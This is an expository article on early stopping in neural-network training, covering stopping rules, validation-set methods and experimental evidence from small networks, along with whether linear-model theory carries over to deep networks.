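# Early stopping in neural networks: the evidence that it improves generalisation, and whether the theory for linear models carries over to deep networks

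## What early stopping is, and three questions about transfer

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it can. Usually, the person training the model sets aside some labelled examples, measures the model's error on them at intervals, and keeps the copy with the lowest error. People stop early because, past some point, further training can make a model better on its training examples but worse on new ones.

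Neural-network researchers began using early stopping around 1990, when networks were small. Statisticians have since worked out when and why it helps in linear models, which are simpler. People often apply the same explanation to deep networks, although deep networks are not linear models. Recent experiments have drawn attention to the question of whether that explanation carries over.

### Training by gradient descent

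A model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, using adjustable numbers called weights. A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A deep network has many layers. The training set consists of inputs and their correct answers, called labels. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Squared loss, for example, averages the squared differences.

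Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to letting a ball roll a little way down a dark hillside, stopping it, and letting it roll again. At each step every weight $\theta_i$ changes according to

$$\theta_i \;\to\; \theta_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the slope over the whole training set is slow, so most people estimate it from a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image networks on 7,000 pictures in batches of 128, which makes 55 steps to the epoch, and ran them for 1,500 epochs, or 82,500 steps.

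Theorists often prefer gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then follow a smooth path, $d\theta/dt = -\partial J/\partial\theta$, and the stopping time is a point $t$ on that path instead of a count of steps. Dodier's *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* treated the training of a linear network this way in the 1990s, and many later theorists have done the same because it often allows an exact solution.

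Gradient descent uses the training set, and the validation set is for making choices, including when to stop. The test set is used only for the final estimate of error on new data. Hanada warns against confusing validation and test data, because choosing the epoch with the lowest test error fits that choice to the test set, so the lowest test error is no longer a fair estimate of error on new data. Many experiments plot test error against time and mark its lowest point. This shows the most that stopping could have gained with hindsight, and a rule that relies only on a validation set will gain less on average.

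### Overfitting and the U-shaped curve

Early stopping guards against overfitting. Hanada illustrates overfitting by fitting a polynomial of degree five to six points scattered around the parabola $y = x^2$. The polynomial has six coefficients, so it can pass through all six points exactly. The fitted curve does, but swings wildly outside the region of the data because its coefficients reproduce the scatter as well as the parabola.

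The scatter is an example of label noise, the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs. Some label noise comes from labelling mistakes. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, shows mislabelled images from MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits. Other label noise is inherent in the problem, so cleaning the data can't remove it. For example, the same atmospheric pressure sometimes precedes rain and sometimes a clear sky.

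A calculation with a single weight shows how noise can produce a turning point. Suppose the true rule is $y = x$ and the model predicts $wx$, so the right weight is $w = 1$. There is one training example, with $x = 1$, and noise has raised its label from 1 to 1.5. The training loss is then $(w - 1.5)^2$. If training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.25, each step halves the distance between $w$ and 1.5. On new inputs of size 1, the excess risk, meaning the expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, is $(w - 1)^2$.

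| Steps | Weight | Training loss | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 0.035 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 1.406 | 0.009 | 0.165 |
| no limit | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The training loss falls at every step, but the excess risk falls for two steps and then climbs to sixteen times its lowest listed value. Under gradient flow, the weight would reach 1 at time $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$, and stopping there would cancel the noise altogether.

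If the noise instead pushes the label down to 0.5, the weight rises from 0 towards 0.5 and never reaches 1. The excess risk falls throughout training, so stopping early only does harm. Even in this tiny case, whether there is a turning point depends on the direction of the noise, which no one can tell from the training example alone.

In the textbook picture of training a full-sized model, training error falls throughout, while test error falls at first, bottoms out and then rises, forming a U. Three accounts of how general this pattern is cannot all be right as stated. *Deep Learning with Python* calls it "universal" and says it appears with any model and any dataset. Three decades ago, Amari, Murata and colleagues called the U-shape "folklore" in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* and set out to check it. In their simulations of a small network, early stopping helped only when there were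 fewer than about thirty training examples per weight. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a section of the current textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, early stopping tends to bring little benefit when the labels are clean and the classes truly separable, but is "crucial" when the labels are noisy.

### Loss and classification error

It also matters which error the test curve shows. A classifier's classification error is the share of inputs it assigns to the wrong class. Gradient descent cannot minimise this error directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every assignment unchanged. It instead minimises a smooth loss, most often cross-entropy, which also depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, the cross-entropy for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the model's score in favour of the right class. This loss is close to zero when the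 model is confident and right, and roughly the size of $u$ when it is confident and wrong.

Validation loss and classification error can move in opposite directions. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) includes a long training run of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation classification error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The weights kept growing, and the scores grew with them, so the images that the network still misclassified each added more to the loss, even though there were fewer of them. Stopping at epoch 50, where the loss was lowest, would have kept a network that makes about 40% more mistakes than the final one. This is a single network, and most of the improvement came by epoch 400,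 but it shows that a U-shaped loss curve does not always mean a network is getting worse at its task.

### Interpolation and overparameterised models

A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, so that the training loss is zero. Hanada's polynomial does this with as many coefficients as points. An overparameterised model has more weights than it needs to interpolate. The deep networks commonly used for classification are typically overparameterised, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that they can fit every example even in datasets of millions. Deep Learning with Python demonstrates that even a fairly small network will drive its training loss down when the MNIST labels are shuffled so that no relation remains between image and digit, although its validation loss does not improve.

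Such a network will fit the label noise if it is trained for long enough. Even when it already fits the training data perfectly, a larger network or more epochs can lower the test error. This is one reason the classical view, that fitting noise must harm generalisation, is no longer enough to determine whether early stopping helps.

Classifying every training example correctly is a weaker condition than interpolation. Cross-entropy is above zero for every finite score, so it can always fall further. In the CIFAR-10 run, the training classification error was already 0% at epoch 2,000, with a loss of $10^{-4}$, and by epoch 4,000 the loss had dropped to $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$. Because this kind of training has no natural end, testing whether stopping early would have helped means comparing one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, with another from much later.

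### What makes a model linear

"Linear" refers here to the weights, and the inputs may enter in any way at all. The model $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2$ draws a curve, yet doubling all its weights doubles its output, and that makes it linear in the relevant sense. In general a linear model has the form

$$f(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features, quantities computed from the input by a recipe that stays fixed during training. The recipe can be as odd as one likes (one of Hanada's features is the hyperbolic cosine of a sine). The list can even be infinitely long, if one works with a kernel, a fixed function that measures how similar two inputs are and so stands in for the features. With squared loss and no redundant features, the loss of a linear model is a bowl with a single lowest point, and the path of gradient flow down the bowl has an exact formula.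 That formula is the reason the linear theory is so precise.

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights. In the smallest possible network, $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, which has one weight in each of two layers, doubling both weights quadruples the output. One can still regard the last layer of a network as a linear model whose features are the outputs of the layers below, but training also changes the weights in those layers, and therefore the features.

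### Three questions about transfer

*Does the test error of a deep network reach its minimum before training ends?* In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, a fifth of the training images had random labels, which should strongly favour early stopping. The smaller and shallower models showed the familiar rise in test error late in training. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the random labels, and further training raised it little or not at all. So test error does not always follow a U-shape, and we need to know which networks and which data produce one.

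*Where there is such a minimum, does it have the cause that linear theory gives?* In a linear model, gradient descent fits some directions of the data sooner than others, and noise builds up as it fits the slower ones. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), which analyses a linear model with random fixed features, accordingly finds that training should stop earlier when the data are noisier. A deep network might produce the same curve for another reason, such as the growing scores in the CIFAR-10 run or features that get worse during training. The shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish these causes. The cause matters because linear theory's advice on how the best stopping time changes with the noise or the amount of data may not hold if the cause is different.

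*Can a practical rule find when to stop?* A rule may miss the minimum even if one exists. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split a classifier's validation loss into two parts, one for over- or underconfidence and one for failure to tell the classes apart. The two parts reached their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss was best for neither. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared several validation criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and found that none was best on all of them. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) found, in a test on one medical dataset, that networks trained for a fixed 300 epochs generally predicted patients' outcomes better than networks trained with early stopping.

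The answers for deep networks may differ from those for linear models because a deep network's features can change during training. A linear model's features are fixed before the first step, so training time determines only how far the model has fitted each of them. In a deep network, extra training may both improve the features and fit more noise. A theory that holds the features fixed cannot predict which effect will be larger. It should be most accurate for very wide networks, whose features hardly change.

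## How a validation set decides when to stop

A training run shows the validation error only up to the current epoch. If the error has just risen, overfitting may have begun, or the error may soon fall to a new low. Stopping rules differ mainly in how much evidence of a lasting rise they require before ending the run.

### The procedure

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the labelled data into a training set and a validation set, after putting any test set aside.
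2. Train on the training set alone for one epoch, or for a few.
3. Measure the error on the validation set.
4. If it is the lowest so far, save the weights as the best checkpoint, overwriting the previous one.
5. Apply the stopping rule to the errors recorded so far, and go back to step 2 unless it ends the run.
6. Return the best checkpoint, which is usually not the last one.

Because of step 4, waiting too long costs little except computing time. Stopping too soon can mean never reaching a better network.

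The simplest rule stops training as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check. This works on the smooth U-shaped curves in textbooks but can stop too early on real curves, which are jagged. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* plots one from a small network with two hidden layers of four units each. The validation error went through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the lowest was at epoch 205. Running to epoch 400 to find it took about seven times as long as stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by only 1.1%. The curves are jagged partly because training takes finite steps, which occasionally move the weights a long way, and partly because the validation set is a finite sample and only estimates the true error.

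### Patience and Prechelt's criteria

The most common rule today ends training after a set number of epochs, called the patience, without a new best validation score. Suppose the validation errors in the first six epochs are 0.30, 0.24, 0.21, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. With a patience of 3, training ends after epoch 6 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 3, since the tie in epoch 5 doesn't count as an improvement. With a patience of 4, training would have continued to epoch 7, where the error might have fallen to 0.19.

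Many people also require a minimum improvement, as *Dive into Deep Learning* describes, so that training does not continue for tiny gains. The right minimum depends on the scale of the loss. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), which applies networks to cloud-cover data, therefore sets the minimum as a fraction of the validation loss after 50 preliminary iterations.

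Prechelt defined three other families of rules. Write $E_{va}(t)$ for the validation error after epoch $t$, and $E_{opt}(t)$ for the lowest validation error up to then. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds that minimum:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ ends training as soon as $GL(t)$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. If the best validation error so far is 0.200 and the current one is 0.210, then $GL = 5$. $GL_2$ and $GL_3$ would end the run here, but $GL_5$ would not, because 5 does not exceed 5.

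A rise in validation error may be temporary while the training error is still falling fast. The second family, $PQ_\alpha$, allows for this by dividing the generalisation loss by the recent training progress. Prechelt measured progress over a strip of $k$ epochs, by how far the average training error in the strip lies above the lowest, in parts per thousand:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\text{mean training error in the strip}}{\text{lowest training error in the strip}} - 1\right).$$

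$PQ_\alpha$ ends training when $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$. If $GL(t)$ is 5 and the training error over the last five epochs averaged 0.102 with a minimum of 0.100, then $P_5 = 20$ and the quotient is $5/20 = 0.25$, so $PQ_{0.5}$ lets training continue. If progress slowed until the average was 0.1005 with the same minimum, $P_5$ would fall to 5 and the quotient would rise to 1, so $PQ_{0.5}$ would end training even though the validation error had not changed.

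The $UP_s$ rules stop training when the validation error has risen in $s$ successive strips, regardless of the size of the rises. Each rise is measured from the end of one strip to the end of the next.

None of these rules is guaranteed to stop training. For example, a validation error that stays 1% above its minimum never triggers $GL_2$, and one that alternates between rising and falling never triggers $UP_2$. Prechelt therefore also ended training when progress fell below 0.1, or after 3,000 epochs.

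### How much longer waiting gains

Prechelt compared 14 rules from these families by training networks on 12 real problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. Three random splits each assigned half of the examples to training, a quarter to validation and a quarter to testing. The networks had 24 architectures, made by combining 12 layouts of at most 32 hidden units with two kinds of output unit. Prechelt applied all 14 rules to each of the 1,296 training runs, so differences between the rules do not come from different starting weights.

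| Rule | Training time relative to $GL_2$ | Test error relative to $GL_2$ | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error of any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| $UP_8$ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slow rules at the bottom give a test error about 4% lower than the fastest rule does, but training takes about four times as long. No family of rules had a large advantage. Prechelt recommended fast rules unless a gain of that size is worth the extra time, and $GL$ rules for anyone who plans to train several networks and keep the best. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between problems. All the $GL$ rules did badly on a problem about buildings, where one of the splits was chronological instead of random.

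The 4% is a difference between stopping rules, so it is evidence about how long to wait before stopping early. Prechelt did not compare the rules with training to convergence, so the experiment does not show whether to stop early at all. It also used only small networks and small datasets.

### Choosing a checkpoint and ending a run

Early stopping with patience uses the validation score both to rank checkpoints and to determine when training ends. To separate these uses, Apicella and colleagues trained every network for the full number of epochs and chose the best checkpoint from the whole run. They then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have ended the same run, and chose the best checkpoint up to that point.

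For the 26 tabular datasets, which had at least 1,000 examples each, they used networks with one hidden layer. The number of weights ranged from 0.3 to 50 times the number of training examples, and training lasted up to 20,000 epochs. For the images, they trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell short of the best test score in the full run, as a fraction of that best score.

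For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the shortfall that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded. The macro-F1 score weights rare and common classes equally.

| Data and target score | Chosen by validation loss, full run | Same, with patience | Chosen by target score, full run | Same, with patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 33.5% | 17.1% | 43.4% |
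| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 18.3% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

On the tabular data, the target metric (accuracy or macro-F1) was a better guide than the loss when the whole run was available, but a worse one when it also decided when to stop. This is probably because accuracy and macro-F1 move in jumps. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the validation set in this experiment would contain about 135, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. A network can improve for 20 epochs without classifying one more validation example correctly, and the patience rule then ends the run. The loss responds to every small change in the predicted probabilities, so it is more likely to reach a new minimum in that time. A score used only to rank the epochs of a finished run needs to peak in the right place, but one that also stops the run must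 keep improving without long pauses until it reaches that peak.

The worst failures came when Apicella and colleagues trained the image networks with C-Loss, an alternative to cross-entropy that limits how much a single bad mistake can add to the total loss. With macro-F1 as both target and stopping score, the shortfall rose from 3.7% to 97.2%. The patience limit must have ended those runs when the networks had learned almost nothing. Some networks stay on a plateau for thousands of epochs before they generalise, so any ordinary patience limit would stop them too early.

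On the image data with cross-entropy training, patience did almost no harm, and the choice of score mattered far more. Selecting by validation cross-entropy could lose 18% of the achievable accuracy, even when choosing from the full run. Selecting by validation C-Loss reduced this to 1.6%, with or without patience. No score was best everywhere. The experiment also used only one patience, which was very short compared with the limit of 20,000 epochs. A longer patience would bring the results closer to those for the full run, and a patience as long as the run would select the same checkpoint.

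### Why validation loss and accuracy disagree

Berta and colleagues split the validation loss into two parts, which helps to explain why the loss can rise while a network makes fewer mistakes, as in the long CIFAR-10 run. Calibration error comes from over- or underconfidence, and refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the network's confidence.

Suppose that a two-class network at an early epoch is right on 85% of new inputs and always states a confidence of 85%. Its cross-entropy is

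$$-0.85\ln 0.85 - 0.15\ln 0.15 \approx 0.42.$$

Later the network is right on 90% of inputs but assigns 99% confidence to its predictions. The cross-entropy is now $-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47$, so a rule based on validation loss would keep the early network, even though it makes 50% more mistakes. Lowering the later network's confidence to 90% reduces its loss to about 0.33, which is its refinement error. The 0.14 or so removed was calibration error.

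The growing scores in the CIFAR-10 run are an example of such overconfidence, which is easy to correct after training. Temperature scaling multiplies the network's scores by a single number, fitted on the validation set, and does not change which class scores highest. Berta and colleagues propose doing this after every epoch and selecting the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They tested this on two convolutional networks and three image datasets, with ten runs for each combination. For the smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, selecting by plain validation loss gave 94.6% accuracy and selecting by scaled loss gave 95.1%. The test loss, measured after temperature scaling in both cases, fell from 0.161 to 0.154. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test loss fell from 1.015 to 0.983 but accuracy did not improve.

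These gains are much smaller than the worst shortfalls in the experiment by Apicella and colleagues, partly because Berta and colleagues report averages rather than extremes. The training also differed. Berta and colleagues randomly altered the training images and penalised large weights, which may well have limited the overconfidence.

Berta and colleagues found the same order on 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. On average, plain validation loss reached its minimum first and scaled loss later, while accuracy peaked late. Selecting by accuracy often left a poor loss even after scaling, so accuracy isn't a safe criterion when the predicted probabilities matter. On smaller datasets, the advantage of scaled loss was hard to distinguish from noise.

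Berta and colleagues also found that calibration and refinement were best at different settings in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Here they varied the strength of a penalty on the weights instead of the training time; a stronger penalty corresponds to stopping earlier. With many equally informative features, calibration was usually best at a stronger penalty than refinement was. With a few informative features among many poor ones, refinement was usually best at the stronger penalty. So even for a linear model, the best stopping time may depend on which error one wants to minimise.

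### The cost of held-out data

Picking the lowest of many validation errors makes that error a flattering estimate. An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) asks for a guarantee that takes this into account. For a network from an epoch fixed in advance, a standard inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the true classification error is at most

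$$\text{validation error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples. For the best of $T$ checkpoints, $\ln(T/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$. With 1,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for a fixed epoch and 6.6 for the best of 300. Neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same mistakes, so the actual bias is usually much smaller than this suggests.

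The larger drawback is that validation examples do not train the network. A small validation set gives a noisy error curve, and a large one leaves fewer examples to learn from. Amari and colleagues worked out the best split for very large samples. In *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, Prechelt (1998) calls leaving the validation examples out of training a waste in a real application. A common remedy is to find the stopping epoch with a validation set, then train again from scratch on all the data for the same number of epochs. But the best epoch may differ for the larger set, as *Optimization Variance* (2021) points out. In CIFAR-10 experiments reported in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), the extra data did not help when the number of epochs was fixed, but it did help when the training loss determined the end of the second run.

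### Rules without a validation set

Some rules avoid the split altogether. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the noise in the gradient. The slope of the training loss is an average over a finite number of examples, so it would differ from zero by chance even if the slope of the expected loss on new data were exactly zero. Their rule ends training when the slopes are no larger than chance would make them:

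$$\frac{M}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{\hat\Sigma_k} < 1.$$

Here $M$ is the number of training examples, $D$ the number of weights, $g_k$ the average slope for weight $k$, and $\hat\Sigma_k$ the variance of that slope across examples. With 400 examples and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the slope across them, chance alone produces an average slope of about $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. A measured slope of 0.1 contributes 16 to the average over weights and keeps training going, while a slope of 0.02 contributes 0.64.

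The gradient rule did best where data were scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, Mahsereci and colleagues set aside 60 for validation, but the validation loss never rose, so it gave no stopping point. Training on all 200 with the gradient rule stopped somewhat early but still reached a lower test loss than training on the remaining 140 did at any epoch. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 validation images, a network with about 12 million weights did about equally well under either rule when trained in small batches. When each step used the whole training set, the gradient rule stopped too early and did slightly worse.

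A third test, on classifying companies from the text of their web pages, shows the rule's main weakness. The test loss never rose, but the rule still ended training just as the loss began to flatten. It beat validation-based stopping there because it had 25% more training data, not because it chose a better stopping point. Mahsereci and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes training passes through a network that generalises better before it reaches the minimum of the training loss. If training doesn't, the rule stops too early. Because the rule assumes this turning point exists, it can't be used to test whether a deep network has one.

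Other researchers have tried different signals. *Optimization Variance* measured how much the network's updates differ from one random batch to another, and its stopping points were usually close to those based on test accuracy. *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law* (2021) used the distribution of leading digits in the weights. Training on all the data and stopping by this rule gave higher average test accuracy than holding out a validation set, even one of the best size, though here too the extra data and the rule both contribute to the difference.

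In August 2026, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, went further and calculated the stopping time without any training. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and it gives an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data. For a linear model with weights $a$, inputs $h_i$ and labels $y_i$, the limit on the expected absolute error is, up to a constant,

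$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a\cdot h_i - y_i| + \frac{2C\lVert a\rVert}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ bounds the size of the inputs. If the weights start at zero, training shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so the sum falls and then rises. The exact formula for gradient flow makes it possible to solve for the turning point in advance (there are other data-driven stopping times for linear models).

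Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data and on telling apart two handwritten digits. For the digits, they trained a small network, then froze its hidden layers and retrained only the last layer, which had ten weights, on 10,000 examples. For threes and fives, the calculated stopping time was 342 steps, very close to the 356 steps at which the test loss was lowest. However, stopping early barely reduced the test loss, which was 0.1166 at both points and 0.1172 with unlimited training. When the weights outnumber the examples, as they do in most deep networks, the calculated time is close to zero and the rule fails.

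## Experiments on small networks, 1989 to 2000

In the late 1980s, researchers mostly tried to avoid overfitting by keeping their networks small. Widrow had suggested collecting ten training examples for every weight. With early stopping, researchers could instead use a network that was too large and train it for less time.

### Random points and German speech

Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, tested this in 1989 on an artificial problem. They scattered 64 points in a four-dimensional box and gave them 16 labels at random, four points to a label. They then made a training set and a test set by adding different random noise to the points' positions, leaving the labels unchanged. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4 to 128 units for 10,000 passes through the training set.

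The table gives accuracies for a box twice as wide as the range of the noise. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Hidden units | Weights | Test accuracy after 2,000 passes | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Training accuracy after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 31.1% | 34.5% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| 32 | 640 | 33.4% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 1,280 | 36.1% | 40.8% | 33.6% | 86.9% |
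| 128 | 2,560 | 34.5% | 40.5% | 28.1% | 91.1% |

After 5,000 passes, the largest network performed much better than the smallest one shown, but after 10,000 it performed much worse. Stopping at 5,000 rather than 10,000 improved the result by 12 percentage points for the network with 128 units and by about one point for the network with 8, where a difference of three points is statistically significant. The best stopping time also depended on the noise. All six sizes of network did best after 5,000 passes in this case, but four of the six did best after 2,000 when the noise was as wide as the box, which agrees with linear theory.

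Morgan and Bourlard had already used early stopping in their work on speech. They trained networks on 26,767 short slices of recordings from one speaker to recognise which of 50 German phonemes was being uttered in each slice. Networks with 5, 20, 50 and 200 hidden units classified 54.2%, 62.7%, 60.6% and 59.6% of the test slices correctly, so the largest network was only 3.1 points less accurate than the best one, which had a tenth as many weights. Morgan and Bourlard stopped training each network when its test accuracy ceased to improve. The results are evidence that size matters little with early stopping, but they include no network trained to the end for comparison.

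### Sunspots and exchange rates

Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman studied time series, where data are scarce because nobody can collect more observations from the past. In a chapter of *Connectionist Models* (1991), they predicted the yearly number of sunspots from the numbers in the previous twelve years. The network had eight hidden units and 113 weights, and the records from 1700 to 1920 supplied about 200 examples. They used 22 of those years, chosen at random, as a validation set and kept 1921 to 1979 only for the final test. During training, the error on the test years fell and then rose.

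Their explanation was that a network's effective size grows during training, so a large network stopped early behaves like a small one. At first all the hidden units fit the strongest feature of the data, such as the average. Once the network has fitted that, the next strongest feature causes most of the remaining error, and some units begin to specialise in it. The network fits noise last, provided that the noise is weaker than the real patterns.

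That condition did not hold in their work on currencies. In *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, the same three researchers tried to predict Tuesday's change in the price of the German mark from exchange rates up to Monday, using a network with five hidden units and 501 days of training data. Only 2.5% to 4% of the variance in that change was predictable. Networks trained without any precaution gave hopeless predictions for new days "almost before the training has started", so early stopping could help little. Weigend and colleagues extracted the signal with weight-elimination, a penalty that counts the weights of significant size and drives the others towards zero. Adding random noise to the inputs during training also worked.

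The hidden units of the resulting network stayed in the middle of their range, where their response is almost linear. Weigend and colleagues therefore tried a linear model with the same penalty, and it predicted about as well. For this task, at least, a successful small network was hardly different from the models that linear theory describes.

### Stopping against other remedies

When test error rises during training, another remedy may work better than stopping. In *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann compared early stopping with several other methods and with no remedy. They generated data from known formulas, with and without noise, and trained networks with ten hidden units on 200 to 1,400 examples. For each of 16 problems, they drew six datasets and ranked the methods, giving the same rank to methods whose results did not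 differ significantly. The table shows the average ranks of some of the methods, where 1 is the best possible. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights.

| Method | 5 problems without noise | 11 problems with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, switched on once the validation error rises | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Stopping, with smaller steps after the validation error rises | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Stopping | 3.8 | 3.5 |
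| Weight decay throughout | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Same network, trained to convergence | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Three hidden units, trained to convergence | 6.4 | 5.3 |

This is the clearest early comparison between stopping and training to convergence. Early stopping alone ranked above the same network trained to convergence on 14 of the 16 problems and tied with it on the other two. Using a smaller network instead did not work as well. The best methods began penalising or deleting weights when validation error rose, instead of ending training.

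Early stopping helped even on the problems without noise, and Finnoff and colleagues concluded that overfitting is not only the fitting of noise. Several of their problems included inputs unrelated to the answer, and a network trained on a few hundred examples can find accidental patterns in those inputs. They also warned that the rankings of methods changed strikingly from one problem to the next, so a comparison on a single small dataset can mislead.

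### Why large networks did as well as small ones

By 2000, many people had noticed that large networks did not overfit as badly as they should have. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, set out to measure this and explain it. They used seven problems:

- pronouncing English text, a task called NETtalk
- computing the parity of 7 bits, and of 12 bits
- finding the joint angles that put a robot arm in a given position
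- modelling a robot's sonar readings, with two datasets
- steering a car from camera images

Caruana and colleagues used training sets of only 100 to 1,000 examples, to make overfitting possible. Their networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights. They trained the networks by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, and took small gradient steps. For most tasks they continued training well past the point of lowest test error.

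On four of the seven problems, the largest networks generalised as well as the smaller ones. On the sonar and steering problems they did worse, but the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. A network that was slightly too small generalised worse than one that was far too large. Small networks could also overtrain. On NETtalk, some of them got considerably worse with long training, so Caruana and colleagues recommended early stopping for networks of every size.

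**Overfitting differs between regions of the input.** Caruana and colleagues illustrated this with a curve in two halves. The left half was a gentle wave with five noisy data points, and the right half was a wave with three times the frequency and fifteen noisy points. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the left half but was not flexible enough for the right. One of order 10 did better on the right but overfitted the left, and no order suited both. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves well, using their spare capacity where the curve bent sharply and staying smooth elsewhere. A network starts with small weights, which produce smooth functions, and needs many updates to develop the large weights that can produce sharp bends.

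Training the same networks by conjugate gradient removed much of this advantage. Conjugate gradient is a faster method that takes previous directions into account when choosing each new one, then searches along it for the lowest loss. This lets it make progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat and plain gradient descent barely moves. On the two-part curve, it reached a lower training error than gradient descent but a higher test error. Networks large enough to fit the right half often overfitted the left. Caruana and colleagues suggested that conjugate gradient is better at finding complicated functions, and observed that it usually ended with larger weights.

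Gradient descent's advantage in this comparison may have come partly from early stopping. Caruana and colleagues trained the gradient-descent networks for 20,000 updates while lowering the learning rate to zero, but conjugate gradient found weights with a lower training error, so gradient descent had not reached the minimum.

**Large and small networks learn in a similar order.** Caruana and colleagues trained NETtalk networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved the checkpoint of each that did best on a large test set. They then trained an 800-unit network and, after every epoch, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. The large network came closest to the saved networks in order of size, first the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, and so on. At these points the squared differences were about 200 to 400, while the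 networks' error on the true answers was about 1,600, so their predictions were much closer to each other than to the true answers.

If a large network passes close to every good smaller network during training, then choosing when to stop has much the same effect as choosing the network's size. The result also fits Weigend and colleagues' account of units specialising one feature at a time. However, the detailed comparison covers only one task, and it measures how similar the networks' predictions are without showing what inside the network causes the order of learning.

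### When examples far outnumber weights

In 1995, Amari and colleagues argued that, with enough data, early stopping barely improves generalisation, and using a validation set to choose the stopping time makes it worse.

Let $m$ be the number of weights and $t$ the number of examples. The argument assumes that a network of the same design, with weights $w_0$, generated the labels, and that $t$ is so large that the fully trained weights $\hat{w}$ lie close to $w_0$. One can then choose coordinates in which the excess risk is half the squared distance from $w_0$. For $\hat{w}$, this squared distance averages $m/t$, so training to the end leaves an average excess risk of $m/(2t)$.

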